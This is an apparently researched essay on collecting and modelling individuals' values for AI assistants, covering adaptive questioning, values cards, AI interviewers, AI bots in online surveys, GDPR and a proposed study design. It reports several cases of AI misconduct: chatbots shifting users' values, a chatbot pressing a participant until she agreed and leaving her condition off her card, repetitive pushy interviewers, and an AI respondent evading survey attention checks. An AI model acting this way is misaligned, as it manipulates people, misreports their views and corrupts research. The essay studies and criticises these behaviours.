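Collecting a record can also change the person it describes. Koo and colleagues mostly avoided this by using old messages, but the chatbot Day raised its own topics and had instructions to express boredom. The man who received a high score for power had been playfully "psychoanalysing" the chatbot, which may be weak evidence of how he treats people.

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which talking to a chatbot briefly moved people's reported values towards their own interests, shows the effect more directly. All three of its dilemmas set someone's own interests against obligations to other people. In one, for example, a person had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city although their partner preferred to stay. Of the 200 participants, 150 discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 with each),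 and the other 50 read points from all three models in a fixed text. The researchers had registered the study in advance. They measured how much weight people gave to their own interests as

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

The multipliers are the numbers of questionnaire items behind each score. A positive result means someone gives more weight to personal interests than to social ones. All four groups began slightly below zero. After the second dilemma, the three groups that had talked to a model were above zero. Their scores rose more than the readers' did, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Experiments that try to change people's values tend to have effects of about this size.

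The third dilemma, done without AI, took about six minutes including the questionnaire. By then the differences from the readers ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. The study was a single session with a median length of 29 minutes, so it can't show whether daily conversations would have a more lasting effect.

The shift came mainly from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. People's ratings of their concern for others barely fell, but they looked lower after centring because participants had given higher ratings overall. The same effect is a poor fit for the overstated self-direction in the chats with Day, because the model in that study understated power.

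The cause of the shift is uncertain. Participants who talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read the text, so the extra time to think may have contributed. They were also advising strangers, and someone discussing her own father might be affected more or less. The experiment tested the effect of talking to a model but did not test the effect of being recorded. A person who knows that software will analyse her messages may write more carefully or avoid certain subjects, and measuring that would require comparing people who know with people who don't.

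Participants' opinions of the model did not predict how far their priorities moved, so an assistant's developers could not rely on users to notice the effect. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values before the conversation, by a separate method, or again after a delay. An assistant that builds its record from chats could similarly look for evidence from different days. If the woman sounds unusually ambitious after discussing a job offer with the assistant for ten minutes, it should wait to see whether she still does the following week.

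## Questions that adapt to the person's answers

A fixed questionnaire asks everyone the same questions, so people spend time on many that reveal little about them. In adaptive questioning, an interviewer or a program chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers. Researchers propose this as a remedy for scarce individual records, because a few well-chosen questions could replace many ordinary ones.

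Results from the World Values Survey suggest that adapting questions to a person's answers could reduce the number needed. When Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 50 of a person's statements, its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points, and another 150 statements added only 2.9. They chose the statements at random, so a program that started with the most revealing ones might have reached similar accuracy with far fewer.

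### How much a question can reveal

Suppose an assistant has a record of what the woman told her dying father on the phone, and there are two hypotheses about her. Either she reassures anyone who is frightened, or she made an exception for her father. The uncertainty about two hypotheses with probabilities p and 1 − p is called entropy:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

It is one bit if both are equally likely, and zero if one of them is certain. The expected information gain of a question is the amount by which the answer reduces this uncertainty on average:

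expected information gain = entropy before the question − average entropy after the answer

The table gives the gain for three questions, with invented probabilities that she answers yes.

| Question | If she reassures anyone | If she made an exception | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honesty important to you? | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 bits |
| Would you praise a friend's haircut that you found ugly? | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.03 bits |
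| A colleague is terrified about her test results, and you know they are bad. Would you say they are probably fine? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |

If she answers yes to the last question, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%, and if she answers no, it falls to 10%. Either answer reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. The haircut question moves the probability only to 60% or 40%, which leaves 0.97 bits of entropy. The question about honesty provides no information, because her answer doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true.

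The best next question depends on her answer. If she would reassure the colleague, the assistant could ask about someone who is frightened but has to make plans. If she wouldn't, it could ask what makes her father different. With a fixed questionnaire, everyone would have to be asked both questions.

Someone has to estimate the probabilities, though, and the estimates may be wrong. If the assistant uses 0.9 and 0.1 when the true figures are 0.6 and 0.4, a single yes makes it 90% sure of something that is only 60% likely. The right explanation may also be missing from the list. For example, her mother may have asked her to keep his spirits up, which none of these questions would reveal.

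### Five minutes with GPT-4

An early test with real people came from Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. GPT-4 is long out of date, so their accuracy figures are history, but they compared several ways of asking. They wanted a procedure that minimises

α × effort for the person + β × disagreement between the model's decisions and the person's

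where α and β set how much each matters.

Each of 388 participants spent five minutes on one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 received the conversation so far and was told to generate the most informative next question. Depending on the participant's group, it generated yes-or-no questions, open-ended questions or specific cases to judge. One participant was asked whether stealing bread is ethical if you can afford the bread but the shop is closed.

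For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. For the article topic, two more groups rated existing articles, which the researchers either picked at random or spread across 15 clusters. These ratings were the closest the study came to fixed questions, and it did not include a value questionnaire. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the transcripts or paragraphs to predict their judgments. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer.

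Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs on all three topics. On stealing bread, the only moral topic, that advantage was not statistically significant, with about 30 people per method. Open-ended questions clearly led to better predictions than having people rate existing articles. Participants generally found answering the model's questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

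In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People's general statements about their values may leave out exceptions in the same way, and asking about a specific case can reveal them.

### Calculating the next question

In that study, GPT-4 was only instructed to ask informative questions and did not calculate what each would reveal. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) cites research showing that language models choose poor questions in the guessing game Twenty Questions and lose track of what they have learned.

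Newer systems therefore calculate the expected gain of each question. In an animal-guessing game described in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a language model lists possible animals and writes up to fifteen yes-or-no questions that should divide the list roughly in half. The program then estimates the gain from each one. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) report that choosing questions by expected gain substantially improved results over prompting alone, both in Twenty Questions and in inferring users' preferences. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang and Zollo (2025) trained a model to simulate answers it had not yet received and used these to find the most useful question. Their method consistently beat the alternatives in tests that included opinion polling.

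*VISTA* (2026) applies the idea to surveys about values. After each answer, the program draws 64 possible profiles of the person and uses them to estimate which remaining question would help most with the answers it is meant to predict. That may not be the question that reveals the most about the person in general. A question about religion might reveal a lot about the woman but hardly help an assistant advise her on a job offer. The program can also stop earlier for some people than for others.

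Success at Twenty Questions is weak evidence that a program can learn a person's values. The animal in the game stays the same, but participants in the two-hour interview study changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks, so a program that treats every answer as certain will rule out hypotheses too early. The skill also may not transfer between tasks. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, training language models to imitate a program that calculates the best question did not help them with a task left out of the training.

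Choosing from existing survey questions, as *VISTA* does, also doesn't make them any less abstract. To make them more concrete, the interviewer has to ask about situations.

### Values cards and the moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built their interviews around situations. They wanted a shared guide for AI models, but began by interviewing people individually. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked participants what ChatGPT should consider when it answers.

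Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend may look for one that is open and that suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value. This definition ties values more closely to situations than Schwartz's does.

Many people answer such questions with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot could ask what good the rule protects, or when the participant had lived by it. If she couldn't think of an example, it could ask about someone she admired and what that person would pay attention to. It then drafted a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. She could ask it to change the card.

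The cards distinguish values that a fixed survey question would combine. The paper shows three values that could all be called honesty: matching claims to the evidence, preventing misunderstandings, and speaking in line with one's authentic self.

Participants next judged which values were wiser in a given context. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and each participant read three of them and said whether the person had become wiser. In one, someone who relied on discipline feels exhausted, then finds that curiosity about astronomy motivates them better. If most readers agreed that the person had become wiser, an arrow was added to the moral graph from discipline to curiosity for situations where motivation is a problem. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

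The researchers had GPT-4 make each change in the stories look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants. Giving some participants the reverse story, in which someone drifts from one hobby to the next until discipline helps, would show how much the votes depend on how the story is told.

### What participants thought of their cards

The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented. Participants also saw their own value in the graph beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% considered its position fair. Ratings were lower in two comparison groups of 300 people, who voted on short written statements instead.

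High approval doesn't show that the cards are accurate. In the study with the chatbot Day, even answers based on random value scores received middling ratings.

One published interview shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. The participant began by calling abortion murder. When the chatbot asked about a difficult decision of her own, she said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself. A survey question about abortion would have recorded only her present view. Yet the card, titled "Religious Adherence", omitted this history. Under it, ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage Muslims or Buddhists to follow what she considered a false religion. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users, although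 the study was collecting cards to guide a shared model. It asked twice more whether the card was right, until she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and then thanked her without adding this condition to the card.

The study also merged cards that a language model judged to express the same value. In a follow-up, 95% of participants said the merged card represented them well. Merging is convenient for a shared graph, but a record of one person's values should keep the original card and the conversation that produced it.

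Nobody checked whether participants act on their cards. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people learn what to pay attention to only by living by a value, which makes a card harder to fake than a slogan. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The woman might sincerely describe how she looks for signs that someone wants the truth, then miss them when her father asks. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) interviewed participants and had them respond to dilemmas. It concludes in its subtitle that interviews elicit "traits, not decision policies". The responses to dilemmas were still answers to questions, which are weaker evidence than observed conduct.

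### Eighty thousand interviews in a week

AI interviewers make it affordable to ask many people open-ended questions. Anthropic built one from its model Claude and first tested it in 1,250 interviews with professionals. In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to talk about what they want from AI and what they fear. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, 80,508 people took part in seven days. They came from 159 countries and used 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* says this is probably the largest qualitative study ever.

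This shows that the number of interviews need not be the obstacle, but the result is far from being 80,508 records of people's values. Participants talked about one subject, and all of them already used Claude. Claude also sorted their answers into categories, so any bias it has could affect both the questions and the analysis. The data could become more useful for studying individuals over time, because Anthropic's privacy notice says the company may analyse a person's answers from several studies together.

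Researchers still know little about how well such interviews work. According to *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), most evaluations have looked at the answers the systems collect, which are comparable to those human interviewers get and cost much less. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) cites evidence that AI follow-up questions can deepen answers. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) says it is unclear whether the method works equally well for facts and opinions, and *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) lists the number and phrasing of follow-up questions among the open problems.

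In a broader evaluation, *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) had five AI interviewers question 450 people about weight management, Asian American identity and politics, or the use of AI at work. They also ran the interviewers on simulated participants to find out whether developers can detect problems before involving real people. Across 12 measures, such as how many planned topics the answers covered, the simulated and real results had an average correlation of 0.86. The correlation was lower for participants' comfort (0.60) and overall experience (0.67). None of the measures tests whether a model could use the interviews to predict what participants would say or do next.

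### Interviewers that suggest the answer

An interviewer that chooses its own questions has more opportunities to influence the answers than a printed form does. *SparkMe* (2026) defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the person's answer. The moral graph's chatbot asked several leading questions, including whether consulting the Bible made the Christian participant more confident in her decisions. She said it did, but she might have answered differently if the chatbot had asked what consulting the Bible does for her.

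However, the definition is too broad for adaptive questions about values. The question about the closed shop also introduces new content, but it doesn't hint at an answer. A record of a person's values has to cover new situations, so the problem is hinting at an answer rather than introducing new content.

Developers can use a language model to count leading questions. When Ivey and colleagues tried this, the model agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The count doesn't measure how much leading questions change people's answers. Li and colleagues found no difference between the judgments of people who had answered GPT-4's questions and those who had written a paragraph, but their groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. In another experiment, a conversation with a chatbot briefly shifted people's reported values.

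Persistent questioning can also pressure people. In interviews by Ivey and colleagues, repetitive questioning was the most common failure in the conversations participants rated worst, and one person complained of hearing the same question six times. Real participants who felt uncomfortable often said nothing to the interviewer and left a note afterwards, whereas simulated ones objected openly. A transcript can therefore look harmless even when the person felt pushed. The best protection is probably to let people skip questions and correct the record later, and to keep the full transcript so readers can check whether an idea came from the participant or the interviewer.

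### People who say little

Open-ended interviews may serve articulate people better. Ivey and colleagues reviewed the literature on interviews and found that answers depend on how much people talk, how well they reflect on themselves and how willing they are to disclose private matters. One of their own measures rewards talkativeness:

relevant response volume = sum over all answers of (relevance from 0 to 2 × length)

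If two people make the same fully relevant point, one in 20 words and the other in 100, the first scores 40 and the second 200. The measure is useful for comparing interviewers who question similar people, but it would be a poor way to judge how well a record captures one person's values.

Adaptive questions can also help people who say little, because some need only short answers. Yes-or-no questions did well in the 2023 study, and writing a paragraph unaided takes more skill than judging a case. Someone who can't explain why honesty matters to her may still know at once whether she would reassure the frightened colleague. Since 97% received a values card, few people seem unable to take part, but the cards may not be equally accurate for everyone. To find out, researchers would have to test whether a model predicts the choices of people who gave short answers as well as it predicts those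 of people who gave long ones.

### Records built from different questions

Answers to adaptive questions are also harder to compare. If one woman talks about her father's illness and another about her career, that doesn't show that the second cares less about her family, because the interviewer may never have asked her about it.

The difference may even come from the interviewer. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) uses simulations to study how models' preferences for certain kinds of information shape what they ask next. Models can also become unavailable partway through a study. The study with one-hour interviews had to replace DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V4 between its two groups of participants for this reason.

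That study also shows a reasonable compromise between comparability and detail. Its interviewer asked everyone about the same ten psychological domains, with wording generated for each person, and then added three to five follow-up questions. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, questions about the same domain had an average similarity of 0.61 across participants, compared with 0.34 for questions from different domains. The main questions are therefore roughly comparable, and the follow-ups add detail that doesn't need to be comparable. *VISTA* keeps the wording identical and adapts only the choice of questions, which makes comparison easier but loses the detail that follow-ups provide.

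An assistant that advises only the woman has less need to compare her with other people, but the researchers who train and test it still need to. They also need to ask her some of the same questions again to measure how consistent she is. If the interviewer asks about her father in March and about her brother in April, a different answer may mean either that she changed her mind or that she treats the two men differently.

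## Cost, privacy and the design of a better study

None of the existing records is strong on all six properties.

| Record | Breadth of topics | Depth per person | Situational context | Observed conduct | Repetition over time | Lawful access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 13 topics, from religion to trust | About 242 answers | None | Self-reports only | None, new people in each wave | Free, but users may not pass it on |
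| Schwartz's questionnaire | 19 general values | 57 ratings | None, by design | None | Usually one session | Depends on the research team |
| A week of phone reports | Ordinary activities | About 37 reports | Activity, company, freedom to choose | Self-reports soon afterwards | Seven days | Depends on the research team |
| Two-hour interviews | Life story, work, health, politics | About 6,500 words, plus surveys | As the person tells it | Five games for real money | Surveys and games again after two weeks | Survey answers on application, transcripts closed |
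| Twin-2K-500 | Broad, but few questions on values | 500 answers | Hardly any | None, the games had no stakes | 88 questions again, new studies months later | Public |
| German household panel | Broad, but few questions on values | 949 questions in one year | Household circumstances | Self-reports only | Many years | By contract |
| PRISM | Topics that participants chose | Six conversations | The conversation | Choices between chatbot answers | About a third took part again after two years | Public |
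| Private messages | Whatever people type | About 326 conversations | Rich, with gaps | The messages themselves | Months or years | Hard to share |
| Values cards | One question to a chatbot | One card from 15 minutes | Sometimes a remembered decision | None | None | Merged with other people's cards |

The records closest to real life are the hardest to share. Anyone can download Twin-2K-500, but it contains no decision that required the person to give anything up. Private messages could show the woman reassuring her father about his scan, which is why neither of them would want strangers to read the messages. More money would pay for longer questionnaires, but it would not make private records easier to share.

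### The price of 93,000 records

Jiang and colleagues could use 93,279 records because survey teams around the world had already done the interviews. Suppose someone wanted 500 answers from each of as many people, at the $37 that Toubia and colleagues paid per person:

93,279 × $37 = $3,451,323

That is about $3.45 million before staff, translation and recruitment. The actual payments would be a little higher, because people who drop out also get paid for the parts they finish. Going by the number of people in each wave, Toubia and colleagues paid about $82,000, or $40 for each of the 2,058 complete records.

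The same sum for other methods gives a rough price range:

| Method | Time per person | Payment per person | Payments for 93,279 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM's survey and six conversations | 70 minutes | £10.50 | About £1 million |
| Twin-2K-500 | 2.4 hours | $37 | $3.45 million |
| Two-hour interview, surveys and retest | Just under 4 hours | $90 plus bonuses | $8.4 million |

These figures hold only if people everywhere can take part online for the same pay. In many countries, interviewers would have to visit participants at home, and the interviewers' wages and travel would probably cost more than the payments to participants. Jian and colleagues list high recruitment costs and long timelines among the usual obstacles to representative research. Leaving out the expensive places would be a bad way to save money, because models already simulate people in poorer countries less accurately.

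Still, a large AI company or a group of research funders could afford a few million dollars, so payments alone can't explain the shortage. Another reason may be that few organisations have a reason to pay. A company with millions of users already holds conversations richer than any survey, and it gains little by funding a public dataset that competitors can also use.

### Who answers, and who keeps answering

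Many people refuse to take part in surveys. Pew Research Center reported that the response rate of its telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. A low response rate biases the results only if people who answer differ from those who don't, but in research on values they probably do. People who give a stranger two hours of their time may be more helpful or trusting than their neighbours, and helpfulness and trust are among the traits the researchers want to measure.

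Long questionnaires also tire people. In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality in a Web Survey* (2009), Galesic and Bosnjak told people that an online survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The longer the announced time, the fewer people started and finished it. Answers to later questions were quicker, shorter and more uniform than answers to earlier ones.

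Toubia and colleagues spread their questions over four sessions, which averaged 44, 45, 33 and 24 minutes. About 10% of those who completed the first session skipped the second. Of the 2,154 who completed the first three, 96% returned for the last, which earned them a $10 bonus. Longer gaps seem to lose more people. Only 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants took part in the follow-up two years later, although a follow-up may also stop recruiting once it has enough people.

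Drop-out distorts the results when those who leave differ from those who stay. For example, if the 406 people who left the interview study between its two parts had stayed and repeated only 70% of their survey answers, retest agreement for all 1,458 participants would have been 76.9% instead of 79.5%. A model's predictions would then look closer to that benchmark.

In a study of everyday decisions, people may drop out because of the very events the researchers want to learn about. A participant's decisions in the week her father is dying would reveal a great deal about her values, but she is unlikely to spend that week answering prompts on her phone.

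### AI systems that answer surveys

Researchers who recruit online can't see who is answering. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

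Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that this is overstated. They distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, AI agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate on their own within a platform's pool of participants. They think Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that the third is much harder because good platforms check identities and follow each account over time. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

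Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured how common the problem is in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents, and selected the five that best distinguished the people from the agents. They then ran the survey on seven platforms. On Prolific, 6.0% of respondents failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 19.6% on the Qualtrics panel and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one.

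Since some humans fail too, the share of AI respondents has to be estimated:

share of AI = (failure rate − human failure rate) ÷ (AI failure rate − human failure rate)

If every AI agent fails and people online behave like those tested in person, the share of AI agents is about 4% on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific estimate may be too high, because Prolific's failure rate did not differ significantly from the in-person rate, and people at home can also fail if they look up an answer or paste text.

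The first assumption can also be wrong. One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. If the cost rose in proportion to a survey's length, completing Twin-2K-500 would cost about $110 and earn $37. This expense protects surveys only as long as running such an agent costs more than the survey pays.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint on 5,200 respondents, found even fewer agents, with rates of 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool it used, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings, which may have lowered the rates.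 On the other side, *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* acknowledges that its authors' earlier evidence of bots in a Prolific sample was insufficient, though they still consider such research vulnerable.

According to the preprint, differences in quality between human respondents are a problem several times larger than AI agents. Platforms that recruit their own members provided better data than marketplaces that pass on respondents from elsewhere. These platforms charged more, but cost the least when the researchers counted only data of acceptable quality. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes a worldwide trade in survey-taking. Many of the apparent bots he investigated were people abroad who spoke little English and took surveys for the money.

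Help from a chatbot may be the more serious problem for records of values, because it affects the answers in which people give their reasons. In a pilot study on Prolific, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may not have used a chatbot, but in a separate Prolific sample that Westwood cites, 34.3% said they had used AI for such questions. If the woman has a chatbot explain why honesty matters to her, the record will contain the chatbot's reasons. A language model may then predict her answers unusually well, because a similar model wrote them.

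A retest would not necessarily expose AI-generated answers. Westwood's AI respondent answered one of three personality scales with almost perfect consistency, so highly consistent answers are no longer good evidence that the respondent is a careful human.

### What European law protects

Much of what a record of values contains has special protection in Europe. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers information that reveals, among other things, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation. Organisations may process it only if one of the listed conditions applies, as Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* explains. Explicit consent is one condition, and the law also allows research under safeguards.

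Information that reveals these things only indirectly can count as well. In 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that required some people to declare their private interests, including their partner's name, for publication online (Case C-184/20). Article 9 does not list names, but the Court held that publishing a partner's name falls under the article because it can reveal someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, an ordinary chat log could become specially protected data when a model infers the writer's religion or politics from it, so leaving out direct questions about faith would not be enough to avoid the rule.

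Researchers usually replace names with codes and keep the key to themselves. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court held that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people, according to The National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). The ruling could make plain survey answers easier to share. It helps less with detailed life stories, which can identify someone even without the key.

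The EU adopted amendments to its AI rules on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. It is still debating changes to the GDPR. Digital Policy Alert lists a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias among the AI amendments. Detecting bias means checking whether a system treats some people unfairly, so that legal basis is unlikely to cover a profile of what one user values.

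The proposed GDPR changes are more relevant. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a new Article 25a would clarify when coded data are personal, and scientific research would be defined more clearly and get some exemptions. The Council also wants safeguards on a proposed exception that would let developers use sensitive data to build and operate AI systems. Latvia had objected, in comments to the Council, that an exception for one technology undermines a law meant to treat all technologies alike.

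The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports stronger objections from the privacy group noyb. The group reads the change as letting companies generally use personal data for AI without consent and removing many coded identifiers from the GDPR's scope. The Council maintains that it has kept the current definition of personal data. According to a study for the European Trade Union Institute, described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, companies could also refuse more requests from people who want to see their own data. Such refusals could keep a user from learning what an assistant has inferred about her.

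None of these GDPR changes is law yet. The Council can negotiate only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. A study that starts now must follow the existing rules, and explicit consent is the most straightforward basis for such a study.

### Unique answers and other people's secrets

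A record without a name can still be traced to one person. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019), Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

This is less surprising given that singling out one of about 340 million Americans takes log₂(340,000,000), or about 28 bits of information. A yes-or-no question that divides people evenly provides one bit. Real answers are correlated and seldom divide people evenly, so it takes more than 28 questions, but many records contain hundreds of answers.

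A person who stands out in a dataset can be named only if someone knows matching facts about them from another source. A stranger rarely knows what the woman thinks about divorce, taxes and trust in the police, but her former husband may know all three. Stories are easier to match than survey answers. For example, a death notice in a local newspaper could connect her account of her father's illness to her name.

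The woman's consent doesn't cover what the record contains about her father. Keeping messages on university servers, as Koo and colleagues did, limits who sees his diagnosis but doesn't give him a say. Researchers could delete his side of the conversation, but they would lose the context. "The scan looked good" means something different after "Tell me honestly" than after "I can't take any more bad news". It may be safer to have her describe the situation herself and refer to him as "a close relative who is seriously ill".

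### A study built around decisions

A better study could start with the decisions people make in their own lives and then ask about their values. Most of the methods it would need already exist separately.

Researchers would recruit about 1,000 people in several countries through panels that verify identity, and enrol some of them in person to check the online sample. Everyone would begin with a life-story interview and one of Schwartz's questionnaires, so that researchers could later test how much each method contributes.

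For the next month, an app would prompt participants at random times. Random prompts miss rare events, so participants could also start a report themselves whenever they face a difficult decision. The researchers would have to analyse the two kinds of report separately, because people choose which events to volunteer and may leave out those they are ashamed of. A "not now" button, with an invitation to return later, might keep someone in the study through a bad week.

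Each report should take less than two minutes. The participant would state what she had to decide, who it affected, which options she considered and what she did. The app would ask what had mattered to her only after that, since a list of values at the start might suggest an answer.

Once a week, participants would make a few choices with real stakes. They might choose between $10 for themselves and $15 for a charity, or decide whether to spend ten unpaid minutes helping another participant. The researchers could announce that they will carry out one choice in ten, drawn at random, so that each choice still counts but the payments cost about a tenth as much. They could also vary the sums to find the point at which a participant changes her mind.

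In a short weekly conversation, an interviewer, human or AI, would ask about the reasons behind two or three of the reports, choosing those that could have several explanations. If the woman reassured her father, the interviewer could ask whether she would have done so if he had asked for the truth. Her explanation should be kept separate from the original report, because she may have thought of it afterwards.

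Two weeks later, and again after six months, participants would reread some of the situations they had described, with their decisions removed, and say what they would do now. They would probably remember some of what they had written, which would raise the agreement between their earlier decisions and their new answers, so the retest also needs new situations of the same kind.

The researchers would hide the final week's decisions and some of the choices with real stakes from the models. Each model would predict them from the earlier material, and should have to do so more accurately than four baselines, which are the most common decision, predictions from demographics, predictions from the questionnaire, and a simple rule that she will do what she usually does. Ordinary reports are still self-reports, even when people write them within the hour, so the study would depend on the choices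 with real stakes and on acts that someone else can confirm for evidence of observed conduct. For example, her brother could agree to report whether she told him about the scan.

Outside researchers would send their models to a secure computer and receive only the scores. This would protect the participants and keep the hidden answers out of future training data. The researchers would also have to promise not to identify anyone. EU rules on health data already ban such identification, and a negotiating document published by Table.Media cites the ban as an example. Participants should be able to read, correct and delete their own records.

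### Sixteen reports for one tendency

One report says little about a person's lasting tendencies. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects lasting differences between them, and the rest comes from the occasion. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k reports when a single report has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

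If one report has a reliability of 0.2, sixteen reports reach 3.2 ÷ 4, or 0.8:

| Reports | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.90 |

The 0.2 is an assumption. Three ratings in Schwartz's questionnaire together have a reliability of 0.72, so by the same formula a single rating has a reliability of about 0.46. A single report from daily life should be less reliable, because the questionnaire's three descriptions resemble each other much more than sixteen real situations do.

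Only some reports will concern the value in question. If honesty is at issue in one report out of ten, getting sixteen useful reports requires 160 in total. With seven prompts a day and three quarters of them answered, as in the Polish study, collecting them takes about a month.

The formula also assumes that all the reports measure the same tendency. If the woman treats frightened people differently from people who have to make plans, the researchers would need about sixteen reports about each group, and perhaps two months or more to collect them.

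Paying participants for their time is affordable. At two minutes each, 160 reports take 5.3 hours. The first interview adds two hours, and the weekly conversations and the retests add one hour each, for a total of 9.3 hours. At $15 an hour, about what Toubia and colleagues paid, this comes to $140 per person. With another $20 for the choices with real stakes, 1,000 complete records would cost $160,000 in payments, less than 5% of the $3.45 million. Staff, software, secure computers and payments to people who drop out would raise the total, possibly to several times $160,000.

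Other researchers have already tried much of this design:

| Part of the design | Closest existing work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of everyday situations | Skimina and colleagues' week of phone reports | A longer period, a more varied sample and reports of rare decisions |
| Choices with real stakes | Park and colleagues' five games | Choices that involve family, time or effort |
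| Follow-up on reasons | AI interviews and values cards | Questions about decisions from the same week |
| Retest | The interview study and Twin-2K-500 | A retest of everyday decisions, and one after months |
| Hidden conduct as the target | Predictions of choices in the five games | Predictions of decisions from daily life |
| Controlled access | The interview study's application process, the German panel's contracts | Secure testing of outside models on full transcripts |

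None of the studies compared here combines all these parts or tests a language model on hidden decisions from people's daily lives. A pilot with 50 people could first measure the reliability of a single report. If that were 0.1 instead of 0.2, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 36 useful reports, and collecting them would take ten weeks instead of a month.
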